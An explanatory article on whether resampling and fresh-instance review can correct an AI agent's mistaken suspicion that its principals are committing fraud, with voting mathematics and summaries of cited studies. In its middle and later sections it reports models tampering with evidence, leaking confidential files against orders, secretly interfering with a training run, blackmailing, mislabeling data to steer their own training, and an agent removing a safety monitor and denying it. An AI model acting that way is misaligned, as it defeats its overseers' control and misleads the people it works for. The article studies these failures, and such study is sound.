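# Resampling and clean-context review as checks on an AI's suspicion of wrongdoing

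## What an AI's suspicion of wrongdoing is, and two ways of asking again

A language model is a program that continues text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, an email account or a payment ledger, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Companies now give agents work that used to go to bookkeepers and assistants. Such work turns up records that look wrong, and an agent may come to suspect the people who gave it the job. It may be right, or it may have misread an ordinary transaction. Before acting, it can test its judgment without asking anyone, either by answering the same question several more times or by giving the records to a fresh copy of the same model that has seen none of the work so far. How useful each test is depends on what would have caused a mistake, which in turn depends on how an agent reaches a conclusion.

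### How an agent works through a task

The model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce each token, it processes its context, which consists of its instructions, the documents it has opened, the results of its tools and its own earlier output. It uses its weights, billions of numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every possible next token from that context. Ordinary software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. When the output contains a command, such as one to open a spreadsheet, the software runs it and adds the result to the context.

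The agent's own guesses stay in its context alongside the evidence. If it wrote at step 3 that a supplier "looks like a shell company", that phrase is still there at step 40 and is part of the input for every token that follows.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. Thousands of instances of one model may run at once. They have the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge and habits of judgment, but no instance has another's context unless text passes between them. This can happen easily. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated research project in which a new instance of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro started from a simple prompt and a minimal log. Within a few steps, it had read the team's chat history and found objections there that it had supposedly raised earlier in the project.

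### Suspicion, verdict and action

In an invented example, an agent is reconciling a company's accounts, which means matching each payment to a document that justifies it. It finds three payments of $9,800 to a firm whose registered address is the home of one of the company's directors. The contracts folder holds no contract with that firm. Each payment is just under $10,000, an amount at which a company might well require a second signature. The payments are rent under an approved lease with the director's firm, but the lease is filed elsewhere and the agent has not seen it.

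The agent starts with a suspicion, which is a possibility that its reasoning has raised but not settled. Here, it suspects that the director is siphoning off money. A verdict is the model's conclusion on whether the case shows wrongdoing. It can be yes, no, or that the records are not enough to tell. An action is whatever the agent does next. It might finish the reconciliation and flag the three lines, ask the finance manager for the contract, refuse to sign off, freeze the supplier's account or write to the police. Any of these could follow the same verdict, and an agent can also act on a suspicion without reaching a verdict. Because the payments are innocent, a verdict of wrongdoing would be a false alarm, whatever the agent did next.

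Verdicts and actions are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because stating a verdict can itself be a way of acting. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instruction, and asked them to label whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, transcripts with that label would serve as negative examples in training, which would discourage such refusals in future models. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When transcripts labeled "compliant" would serve as the negative examples instead, the error rate on the same transcripts fell to 3.3%. In some of its written reasoning, the model acknowledged the refusal but justified the false label by its effect on training.

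The researchers picked transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend, so the figures are weak evidence of how Claude compares with other companies' models. Still, the results suggest that if someone asks a model for a second opinion on the three payments and mentions that a "yes" will go straight to the police, the answer may reflect the model's view of calling the police.

### Why a false alarm is costly

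The agent can easily undo some actions, such as writing a note or freezing an account, but it cannot recall an email to investors or the police. If it sent one because somebody had put a lease in the wrong folder, the director would face questions about fraud. Lynch and colleagues discuss simulated runs in which a model leaked its user's files to warn the people he was deceiving. They argue that refusing any further help is safer, because a model can be mistaken about its user's guilt.

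Waiting can also do harm. If the director really is stealing, asking about the payments gives the director time to alter the records, and a fourth payment may go out in the meantime. A check that the agent can run by itself is appealing largely because it alerts nobody and delays the work very little.

Scale makes the problem worse, because a bookkeeper who mistakes rent for theft does so in one office, while a popular model can make the same mistake in many offices at once. Suppose, hypothetically, that instances of one model review 10,000 ledgers, 20 of which contain fraud. They catch 18 of the 20 and raise false alarms on 2% of the other 9,980, or about 200 ledgers. Roughly eleven out of every twelve alarms are therefore false.

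How much asking again helps depends on what caused those 200 errors. If they are due to chance, they will be scattered across the innocent ledgers, and asking again would correct most of them. If they come from a bias in the model's weights, they will cluster on one kind of record, such as rent paid to a director, and any instance that reads such a record will tend to make the same mistake.

### What developers ask of their models

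Developers have dealt with this mainly by limiting what a model may do about a verdict. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should think and behave. If Claude reaches a conclusion in serious conflict with values that most people share, it is to treat the conflict as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step appears. The document also notes that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are correlated and their mistakes compound.

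The advice on conduct favours cautious options. Claude should "raise concerns before undertaking a task", as Lynch and colleagues quote it, or decline to continue, and it should not take unauthorised steps with a user's data. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle once other options have run out. But it asks Claude to treat such whistleblowing as ruled out for now, because it does not think Claude's judgment is good enough yet and believes mistakes could do serious harm.

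OpenAI has reached a similar position by a different argument. Its rulebook, the Model Spec, arranges instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules above those of developers and users. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Lynch and colleagues quote a clause from the version of the Spec in force that summer, which says a model must not take on additional goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and lists whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples.

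On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts new weight on judgment in situations that instructions do not explicitly address. The text of the new Spec indicates that this is not permission to step in when something looks criminal.

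Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's. The model may raise overlooked consequences, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. The new version also adds a note against getting around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, which would cover an agent that has a second agent send the email. And the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task shows signs of being a test. The ban on whistleblowing therefore probably carried over in substance, though this evidence doesn't establish its current wording.

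Models may not fully live up to these documents. OpenAI concedes that its own models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

An agent can follow its guidance perfectly and still suspect someone wrongly. If it politely raises its concern with the finance manager, as Anthropic advises, it has still told the manager that a director may be stealing.

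### Why the same question can get different answers

Put the three payments to a model ten times, with an identical context each time, and it may not return the same verdict ten times. The main cause is deliberate. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

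The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model has written "These payments look", the only likely next words are "suspicious" and "routine", and "suspicious" scores half a point higher. The software picks "suspicious" 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

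In practice, an agent usually reaches a verdict after hundreds or thousands of such draws. An early draw can determine whether the agent starts by listing the signs of a shell company or by considering where else a contract might be, and all the later draws build on that start.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of tokens but does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the two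 answers diverge from that point.

Sampling noise is any difference between answers that comes only from this randomness in generating text. It carries no information about the director.

### Resampling and clean-context review

Resampling means drawing several answers from one model on the same input, so that the answers differ only by chance. In the payments case, someone would save the agent's context just before the verdict and have the model answer, say, nine times. If it finds wrongdoing seven times and an incomplete file twice, the agent's original verdict was partly luck, and a majority vote may be more reliable than any single answer, under conditions set out in probability theory. But all nine answers start from the same saved text, so if the agent called the firm a shell company at step 3, that remark is part of the input every time.

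Clean-context review means putting the case to a new instance of the same model that has none of the first session's history. The new instance receives a case file and a neutral question about what the records show. The case file contains the records on which the verdict rests, without the model's own commentary on them. Here, those are the three bank entries, the firm's registration and a listing of the contracts folder. The new instance doesn't see the remark about a shell company. It also doesn't inherit any drift, which is the movement of a verdict within one session that comes from the model's own earlier words and acts rather than from new evidence.

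The file can still bias the review. If the first instance chooses the records, its suspicion can influence the choice, and it might leave out the regular monthly dates that would have suggested rent. The two methods can also be combined by having several new instances each read the same file once.

Both methods use the same weights, so if training has left the model inclined to read payments to a director's firm as theft, all nine samples and every new instance will have that bias. Neither method finds the lease, either. Nine samples or nine new instances would all be based on the same empty contracts folder, and they could agree unanimously that the director is stealing. To find the lease, somebody has to open the other folder or ask a person who knows about it.

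## What repetition can correct in theory

An agent may mistake the director's rent for theft because of random variation in its answers, reliance on its own earlier guesses, a bias from training, or misleading records. Each way of asking again changes only some parts of the first attempt, so each can correct only some of these errors.

### Four sources of a wrong verdict

Sampling noise can cause false alarms. If a model would mistakenly find wrongdoing in 20 of every 100 answers sampled from one saved context, an agent that takes a single answer has a one-in-five chance of a false alarm.

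Drift raises the chance of a verdict of wrongdoing during a session. Once the agent has called the supplier a shell company, it searches for other signs of one and describes whatever it finds in those terms. By step 40, that chance may have risen from 20% to 80% even though no new facts have turned up. How often real agents behave like this is an empirical question.

A trained bias is a tendency to judge a certain way that is stored in the model's weights. For example, newspapers report on directors who siphon off money through private firms but have little reason to report on those who rent a warehouse to their own company at a fair price. A model that learned from such text might associate payments to a director's firm with theft. If the bias is strong enough, the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, which is called a self-consistent error.

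Finally, the records can be misleading or incomplete, as they are without the lease, and it is not always obvious whether an error comes from the records or the model. Dietrich and List (2004) offer a useful test in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They imagine an ideal observer who does not know the truth but interprets the available evidence as well as anyone could. If that observer would also conclude that the director is stealing, the records are misleading. If the observer would say that the records don't settle the matter, but the model keeps answering "theft", the model is at fault. The rent case looks like the model's fault, since three payments and an empty folder justify asking a question but fall well short of proof. But the gap in the records allowed the bias to affect the answer, and many real errors probably have both causes.

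Let $p(w, c, e)$ be the chance that a single answer on an innocent case is a false alarm, where $w$ is the weights, $e$ is the records and $c$ is everything else in the context. Resampling draws another answer with the same $p$. Clean-context review replaces $c$ and so draws an answer with a different $p$, which is lower if the first session had drifted toward suspicion.

### Five ways to repeat a judgment

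People who say that they "asked the model again" may have done any of five things.

| What someone repeats | What stays the same | What can come out differently |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | Weights, records, the session and all the reasoning before the verdict | The last few words |
| The reasoning from before the suspicion arose | Weights, the records opened by then, the earlier part of the session | The reasoning, including any drift after that point |
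| The whole task | Weights, instructions and the files on the system | The reasoning, the drift and the choice of records to open |
| A new instance's reading of the case file | Weights and the selected records | The reasoning, free of the first session's remarks |
| A new instance's reading of the first instance's summary | Weights and the first instance's account of the case | The reasoning about that account |

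Redrawing only the final answer doesn't take much compute, but it reveals little. Once the agent has written two pages arguing that the firm is a front, "wrongdoing" is almost certain to be the next word, and nine redraws will give the same answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in résumé screening by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no causal effect on the answer, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

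Macar and colleagues developed a method that cuts a model's reasoning at a chosen sentence, has the model write the rest again 100 times, and compares the outcomes. In one experiment, four open models played an email assistant that was about to be shut down and had discovered an executive's affair. For each model, the researchers started from 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. A deleted idea often returned a few sentences later, so they counted how many times they had to resample to keep it out. Remarks about self-preservation stayed out after about one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to the outcome. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them affected the outcome more.

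An accountant could apply the same count to the remark about a shell company. If the remark rarely comes back, it was mostly chance, but if it comes back in nearly every redraw, it must come from something the cut left in place, such as the weights, the records or the earlier part of the session.

Cutting just before the first openly suspicious sentence may be too late. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then pasted longer and longer portions of that reasoning under the same question with the hint removed. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted more, and the rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence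 responsible. The experiment shows that text that looks like ordinary reasoning can carry a bias, but not how common this is, because they picked questions on which the hint had worked.

Rerunning the whole task is the only item in the table that could turn up the lease, since a second run might open the folders in a different order. Disagreement between runs is then harder to interpret, because they may have seen different evidence. A rerun also needs a copy of the files as they were at the start. If the first run froze the supplier's account, a second run on the live system would find it frozen and might count that as another sign of trouble.

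A new instance is in a much worse position if it reads the first instance's summary instead of the case file, because the summary replaces three bank entries with the phrase "payments to a suspected shell company".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a classical voting model, due to Boland, Proschan and Tong, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that a new instance copies a summary's mistaken verdict of wrongdoing 60% of the time, and otherwise judges from the records, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Its overall chance of a false alarm is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 62%. A majority vote of eleven such instances would be wrong about 80% of the time. With the same 5% rate, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong than a single instance once the instances copy the summary more than about 47% of the time.

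### What a vote does to the error rate

Suppose someone draws an odd number $n$ of answers on an innocent case, each with the same chance $p$ of a false alarm, and reports wrongdoing if more than half of the answers find it. The chance that the vote raises a false alarm is

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance of exactly $k$ false alarms among the $n$ answers. With 11 samples, the sum runs from $k = 6$ to $k = 11$. If $p$ is 30%, the chance of six false alarms is 5.7%, of seven 1.7% and of eight 0.4%, and the remaining terms add less than 0.1%. The total is about 8%, so the vote removes almost three quarters of the risk. If $p$ is 65%, the total is about 85%, so the vote increases the risk.

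If the model gives one answer to a case more than half the time, a majority vote will give that answer even more often. This also applies when the fraud is real. A vote of eleven catches 92% of frauds that a single answer would catch 70% of the time, but only 15% of those it would catch 35% of the time.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent once the case is fixed. Human voters rarely satisfy this, but resampling does. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that the binomial formula holds exactly for yes-or-no answers drawn separately from one model with the same prompt and settings. It may no longer hold if the prompt, model version or serving conditions change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, report almost no dependence between repeated answers to a single problem in the data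 they examined.

The split in a vote can't be used to tell whether each answer is more likely to be right or wrong. Sasahara and colleagues show that the chance of seeing a particular split is the same whether each answer is right 70% of the time or wrong 70% of the time. An 8–3 split therefore looks the same when voting helps as when it hurts. Disagreement is also common when voting works well. When each answer is right 90% of the time, a vote of 20 is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two answers dissent from the majority about 61% of the time.

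Experiments on exam questions confirm that this also happens in practice. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) includes a test of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On 37 questions that the model got right only about 13% of the time, taking the consensus answer lowered its accuracy by nine percentage points. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this effect backfire. In its experiments, two tests that used only a few early samples could not prevent it.

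The counting rule matters because a verdict can also be "not enough to tell". Suppose a model answers "wrongdoing" 40% of the time, "innocent" 35% and "not enough to tell" 25%. If the most frequent answer wins, a large enough sample will almost always return "wrongdoing", although 60% of the answers don't support it. Bay and Yearick describe this as the vote converging on the model's most common answer. Returning "wrongdoing" only when more than half of all answers are "wrongdoing" avoids the problem.

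One could also require more than a bare majority. If an alarm needs nine votes out of eleven, the risk of a false alarm in the innocent case that each answer has a 65% chance of flagging falls from 85% to 20%. But a fraud that each answer has a 70% chance of recognising then triggers an alarm only 31% of the time, compared with 92% under a simple majority. And an innocent case that looks guilty in 90% of answers still triggers an alarm 91% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows how to choose a threshold when false alarms and misses have different costs, using votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It also shows that shared errors can change the best threshold and leave some risk of a wrong decision however large the committee.

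Whoever runs the vote must fix the number of samples beforehand. If each answer has a 30% chance of being a false alarm when the case is innocent, someone who can keep drawing until "wrongdoing" takes the lead will eventually get that result in 43% of innocent cases.

### A hundred innocent cases

In practice $p$ varies from case to case. In another invented example, a model reviews 100 innocent ledgers. On 90 of them, each answer has a 5% chance of being a false alarm. The other ten contain something the model tends to misread, so each answer has a 90% chance of being a false alarm.

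A single answer per ledger produces 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false alarms from the easy ledgers and 10 × 0.9 = 9 from the difficult ones, or 13.5 in all. A vote of eleven removes nearly all the false alarms from the easy ledgers, cutting the chance of one to about six in a million per ledger. On each difficult ledger, the chance rises from 90% to 99.97%, so the total is about 10. Three votes per ledger would already achieve most of this reduction, bringing the total down to 10.4.

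Using only the average chance of a false alarm makes the vote look far more effective than it is. The average is 13.5%, from which the formula predicts 0.15 false alarms per hundred ledgers, but the true figure is 10. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that, as the number of votes grows, the error rate falls only to the share of cases in which something common to all the voters makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. Here that share is ten in a hundred. If there are no such cases, the error rate falls toward zero as votes are added.

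Bay and Yearick have a measure of how much this clustering costs. They treat repeated answers to one problem like several people from one household in a survey, who tend to resemble each other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers on the same case, measured across the whole set of cases, then $n$ answers are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. For the hundred ledgers $\rho$ is about 0.56, so eleven answers on one ledger are worth 1.7 and even a million would be worth only 1.8. This applies to estimating how often the model raises false alarms in general. An auditor who wants to know that should spend eleven answers on eleven ledgers. It does not contradict the independence of answers within one ledger: the correlation comes entirely from the difference between easy and difficult ledgers.

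Suppose that five of the ten difficult ledgers are difficult only because of drift, and that their chance of a false alarm drops to 5% in a clean context. One clean-context review of each ledger then gives 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.9 = 9.25 false alarms. That is slightly better than eleven samples from the old context, and it takes one review per ledger instead of eleven. A vote of eleven clean-context reviews gives 5.

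Combining voting with a clean context removes 8.5 false alarms, more than the 3.5 that voting removes alone plus the 4.25 that a single clean look removes. In the old context, voting slightly increases false alarms on the five drifted ledgers. A clean context brings the chance of a false alarm on each of them below one half, and voting then lowers it further.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that drift accounts for half of the ten difficult ledgers, because a single clean look beats the vote of eleven only if drift accounts for at least five. It also assumes that the clean context omits nothing useful. If the finance manager mentioned a lease at step 12 and nobody recorded it in the case file, the new instance may do worse than the old one. The five false alarms that remain after a clean vote come from trained bias, misleading records or both, and the vote cannot show which.

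### Condorcet's theorem and jurors who share a file

The mathematics of voting on facts goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. He assumed that jurors err independently and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the jury grows. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a large jury settles close to each juror's chance of being right, which is above one half.

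The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that voters who don't influence each other are independent. Jurors who never speak to one another will still err together if the same convincing liar testified to all of them. Likewise, instances of one model can err together even if they exchange no messages.

According to Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Ladha showed in 1992 that the theorem's limit still holds if the average correlation between voters is low enough. Pivato extends the result to other kinds of vote, provided the average correlation becomes small as the population grows. A large electorate might meet this condition, since two random citizens may have little in common. Repeated samples from one model don't meet it, because their correlation stays the same as more are added. Across the hundred ledgers, any two answers on the same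 ledger have a correlation of 0.56 whether there are eleven answers or eleven thousand. Using different models helps only to a limited extent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is equivalent to about two independent votes.

Dietrich and List find a different limit, which better describes an AI reviewing a case file. In Condorcet's model, the truth affects each juror's vote directly, as if every juror had gathered separate evidence. But in a courtroom, the truth affects the votes only through a single body of evidence that all the jurors share, so their votes are independent only once that evidence is fixed. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well.

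Dietrich and List use this to prove a two-part theorem about juries in which each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as the ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 100%, but the chance that the majority is right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors therefore corrects mistakes in reading the file but not mistakes in the file itself. If 5% of innocent cases produce records that even the ideal observer would take for proof of theft, a jury of ten million will convict in nearly all of that 5%.

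This is optimistic for a model with a trained bias, because on some files the model is more likely than not to depart from the ideal reading. On those files, a larger vote also moves away from the ideal observer. The encyclopedia describes a later theorem that allows for such cases. It requires only that voters' competence lean the right way overall: a 60% chance of being right must be at least as common as a 40% chance, a 90% chance at least as common as a 10% chance, and so on. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarise the result as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

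That condition could easily fail for an agent checking a suspicion, because it only checks cases that already look bad. If someone rechecks only those of the hundred ledgers that raised an alarm on the first answer, they will review 4.5 easy ledgers and 9 difficult ones, so two thirds of the innocent ledgers under review are of the kind the model usually gets wrong. One further answer on each would leave 8.3 false alarms, while a vote of eleven further answers would leave 9. The larger vote does worse because a single answer on a difficult ledger has a one-in-ten chance of being right by luck, and the vote removes that chance. Relying on luck would be a mistake, since a real fraud could escape in the same way. But a resampling method that performs well on a random set of ledgers may do much less for the ones that prompted a second look.

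The encyclopedia describes a general tension. To make votes independent, one has to hold fixed everything the voters share, including the misleading document or the confusing fact, but then there is no reason to assume that the voters are more often right than wrong. Resampling is an extreme case because the samples are automatically independent, and whether repetition helps depends on whether the model reads this particular file correctly.

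### How much agreement should convince anyone

Even when nobody knows how the model will read a file, one can calculate how much agreement among its answers should change one's mind. Suppose that 1% of directors in such cases are stealing, and that 90% of guilty cases and 10% of innocent cases look guilty to the model, meaning that its answers about them tend to find wrongdoing. Suppose also that all eleven samples find wrongdoing.

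Eleven agreeing samples establish that the case looks guilty to the model, which happens nine times as often in guilty cases as in innocent ones. This likelihood ratio of nine raises the odds of guilt from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. If one wrongly treated the eleven answers as independent evidence about the director, one would multiply the odds by nine for each answer, or by about 31 billion in total, and the director's guilt would seem almost certain.

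Dietrich and List derive the general formula. With a prior probability of guilt $r$, and with $a$ and $b$ standing for the shares of guilty and innocent cases that look guilty, a unanimous verdict from an ever larger jury brings the probability of guilt to

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-r}{r}\cdot\dfrac{b}{a}}$$

which is below 100% whenever some innocent cases look guilty. Their formula for smaller juries shows how quickly the value of agreement runs out. If each sample matches the way the case looks 90% of the time, one vote for wrongdoing raises the probability of guilt from 1% to 4.4%, three unanimous votes to 8.2% and eleven to 8.3%. A standard of 95% would remain out of reach unless the model misread fewer than about one innocent case in 2,100, however many times one asked it.

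Agreement can even count against the verdict. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up using experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one an estimated 13% of the time. The paper then adds a 1% chance that the line-up is so badly designed that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has the flaw, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Honest witnesses with ordinary memories would hardly ever all agree, so perfect agreement suggests that the line-up was flawed. The paper connects this with an ancient rule of the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, under which a defendant whom all the judges condemned went free.

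The same can happen with samples from a model. If some real frauds are added to the hundred innocent ledgers, and the model recognises each fraud 70% of the time, all eleven samples will find wrongdoing in 2% of the frauds. They will also all find it in 3.1% of the innocent ledgers (31% of the difficult ones and practically none of the others). A unanimous verdict of wrongdoing is therefore mild evidence of innocence, while an 8–3 verdict for wrongdoing multiplies the odds of guilt by 36. These results depend on the invented rates. If the model recognised nearly every fraud every time, unanimity would be evidence of guilt again.

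A tally also discards the content of the minority answers. If each answer about a ledger has a 90% chance of being a false alarm, there is still a 69% chance that at least one of eleven answers will dissent, perhaps by suggesting that the payments are rent and that the lease may be in another folder. Bay and Yearick distinguish between producing a right answer among the samples and picking it out. Every draw makes the first more likely, but a vote cannot do the second when the right answer is rare, so picking it out requires some way of checking.

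## How often verdicts change between samples, and what voting repairs

Running an agent through the same case many times shows how much of its conduct is due to chance. Lynch and colleagues ran each of their simulated misconduct scenarios 20 times per model. Their counts show how much two runs of the same model can differ, but they are only indirect evidence about verdicts because they record the agents' actions, not their conclusions about the people they worked for.

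### Twenty runs of one fraud

In the fraud scenario, an agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder whose startup is closing down. Marcus asks the agent to tell the investors that $180,000 is left to share out. The files also show a $35,000 transfer to Marcus, labelled a consulting fee, and a note in which the company's lawyer tells him not to send any figure until she has approved it.

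OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handled this in three very different ways. In one run it sent the notice to all 11 investors, left the transfer out of its reply when one of them questioned the figure, and replaced the line in the accounts that recorded the transfer. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run it recognised that the figure was too low and refused to send the notice. In a third it sent the notice and then found stronger evidence. It passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer and warned investors not to rely on the notice, although Marcus had told it to stop.

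In 13 of its 20 runs, GPT-5.5 tampered with records that could have been evidence against Marcus. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. An observer would therefore learn little from a second run of DeepSeek V4, but a second run of GPT-5.5 could easily contradict the first.

Some of this variation comes from the simulated characters rather than from sampling noise in the model under test. A second AI system plays Marcus and the other characters and improvises their messages, so two runs may differ because Marcus pressed harder in one of them. Resampling from a single saved context would remove that source of variation and probably give more uniform results.

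Different actions don't always come from different verdicts, either. Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that it was "potentially covering something up" and sent the notices anyway. In the run where GPT-5.5 altered the accounts, it never wrote that anything was wrong, and it may not have reached a verdict at all. The two parts of a decision are easier to separate in the simulated research project, where Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training run. Gemini interfered with the run in 19 of 20 attempts, 11 times secretly and 8 times openly, so it was consistent about intervening but not about hiding it.

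### What one leak in twenty runs can tell

In another scenario, the model is Atlas, an office assistant at an AI company. Atlas finds test results that contradict a safety claim the company is about to publish, and the company's leaders tell it to drop the matter. The researchers counted a disclosure only if the model itself sent confidential material outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 3 of 20 runs. Six other models did it once each and six never did, for a total of nine leaks in 260 runs.

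A count of one in 20 is compatible with a wide range of true rates. Lynch and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which includes a true rate $p$ if the observed share $\hat{p}$ lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, the rates that satisfy this condition range from about 1% to 24%. A cruder formula uses the observed share inside the square root and gives −5% to 15%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval is 0% to 16% for a model that never leaked, and 5% to 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Because these ranges overlap so much, the counts aren't enough to rank the models.

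Three reruns would usually miss such behaviour. If a model leaks in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no leak in three is 0.95³, or 86%. Even at a rate of 24%, three reruns would miss it about 45% of the time. A tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak at the 5% rate.

By the same arithmetic, voting works well against rare actions. If an agent has a 5% chance of deciding to leak, sampling its decision three times and following the majority would reduce that chance to 0.7%. As with the hundred ledgers, this works only if the risk is spread evenly across runs rather than concentrated in a few.

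The researchers wrote and revised the scenarios to find failures, and worked more on some models than on others, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leak in real offices. Claude Opus 4.5 never leaked in the final version, but it had leaked in earlier versions where a human colleague played a more active part. Atlas's concern is legitimate in this story, so the leaks aren't false alarms.

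### Asking for the same judgment again

Studies that ask a model directly for a judgment come closer to measuring verdicts. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarise the facts of each case and the best arguments for both sides, with the names changed. They then asked each of three other models 20 times, at temperature zero, which side should win.

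In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge each of 2,939 Reddit posts three times. The posts came from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly.

Two further studies used models to judge other AI systems. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot answers at temperature zero. The judgments in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) were closer to accusations. Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 runs in which an agent had not covered all the files it was supposed to, and decided whether the agent had admitted this, not mentioned it, or claimed to have done the work.

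| Study | Model giving the judgment | Answers per case | Cases with the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 89.4% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | GPT-4o | 20 | 57.0% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 | 49.6% |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | GPT-4.1 | 3 | 96.1% |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 86.6% |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 80.0% |
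| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 91.1% |

The last column depends partly on the number of answers. If 95% of a model's answers to a question agree, three answers will be unanimous 86% of the time, but 20 answers only 36% of the time. How often a single verdict differs from the majority is more useful for deciding whether to resample. For Claude Opus 4.8 this was 2.3%, so voting would have changed about one verdict in 43.

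Other recent models also repeat themselves most of the time. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), two Claude models gave the same answer in 97.5% and 98.8% of cases when asked an identical moral question some weeks later. A third model, Luna, did so in 85.6%. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models mark law essays three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus repeated its marks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro sometimes changed theirs.

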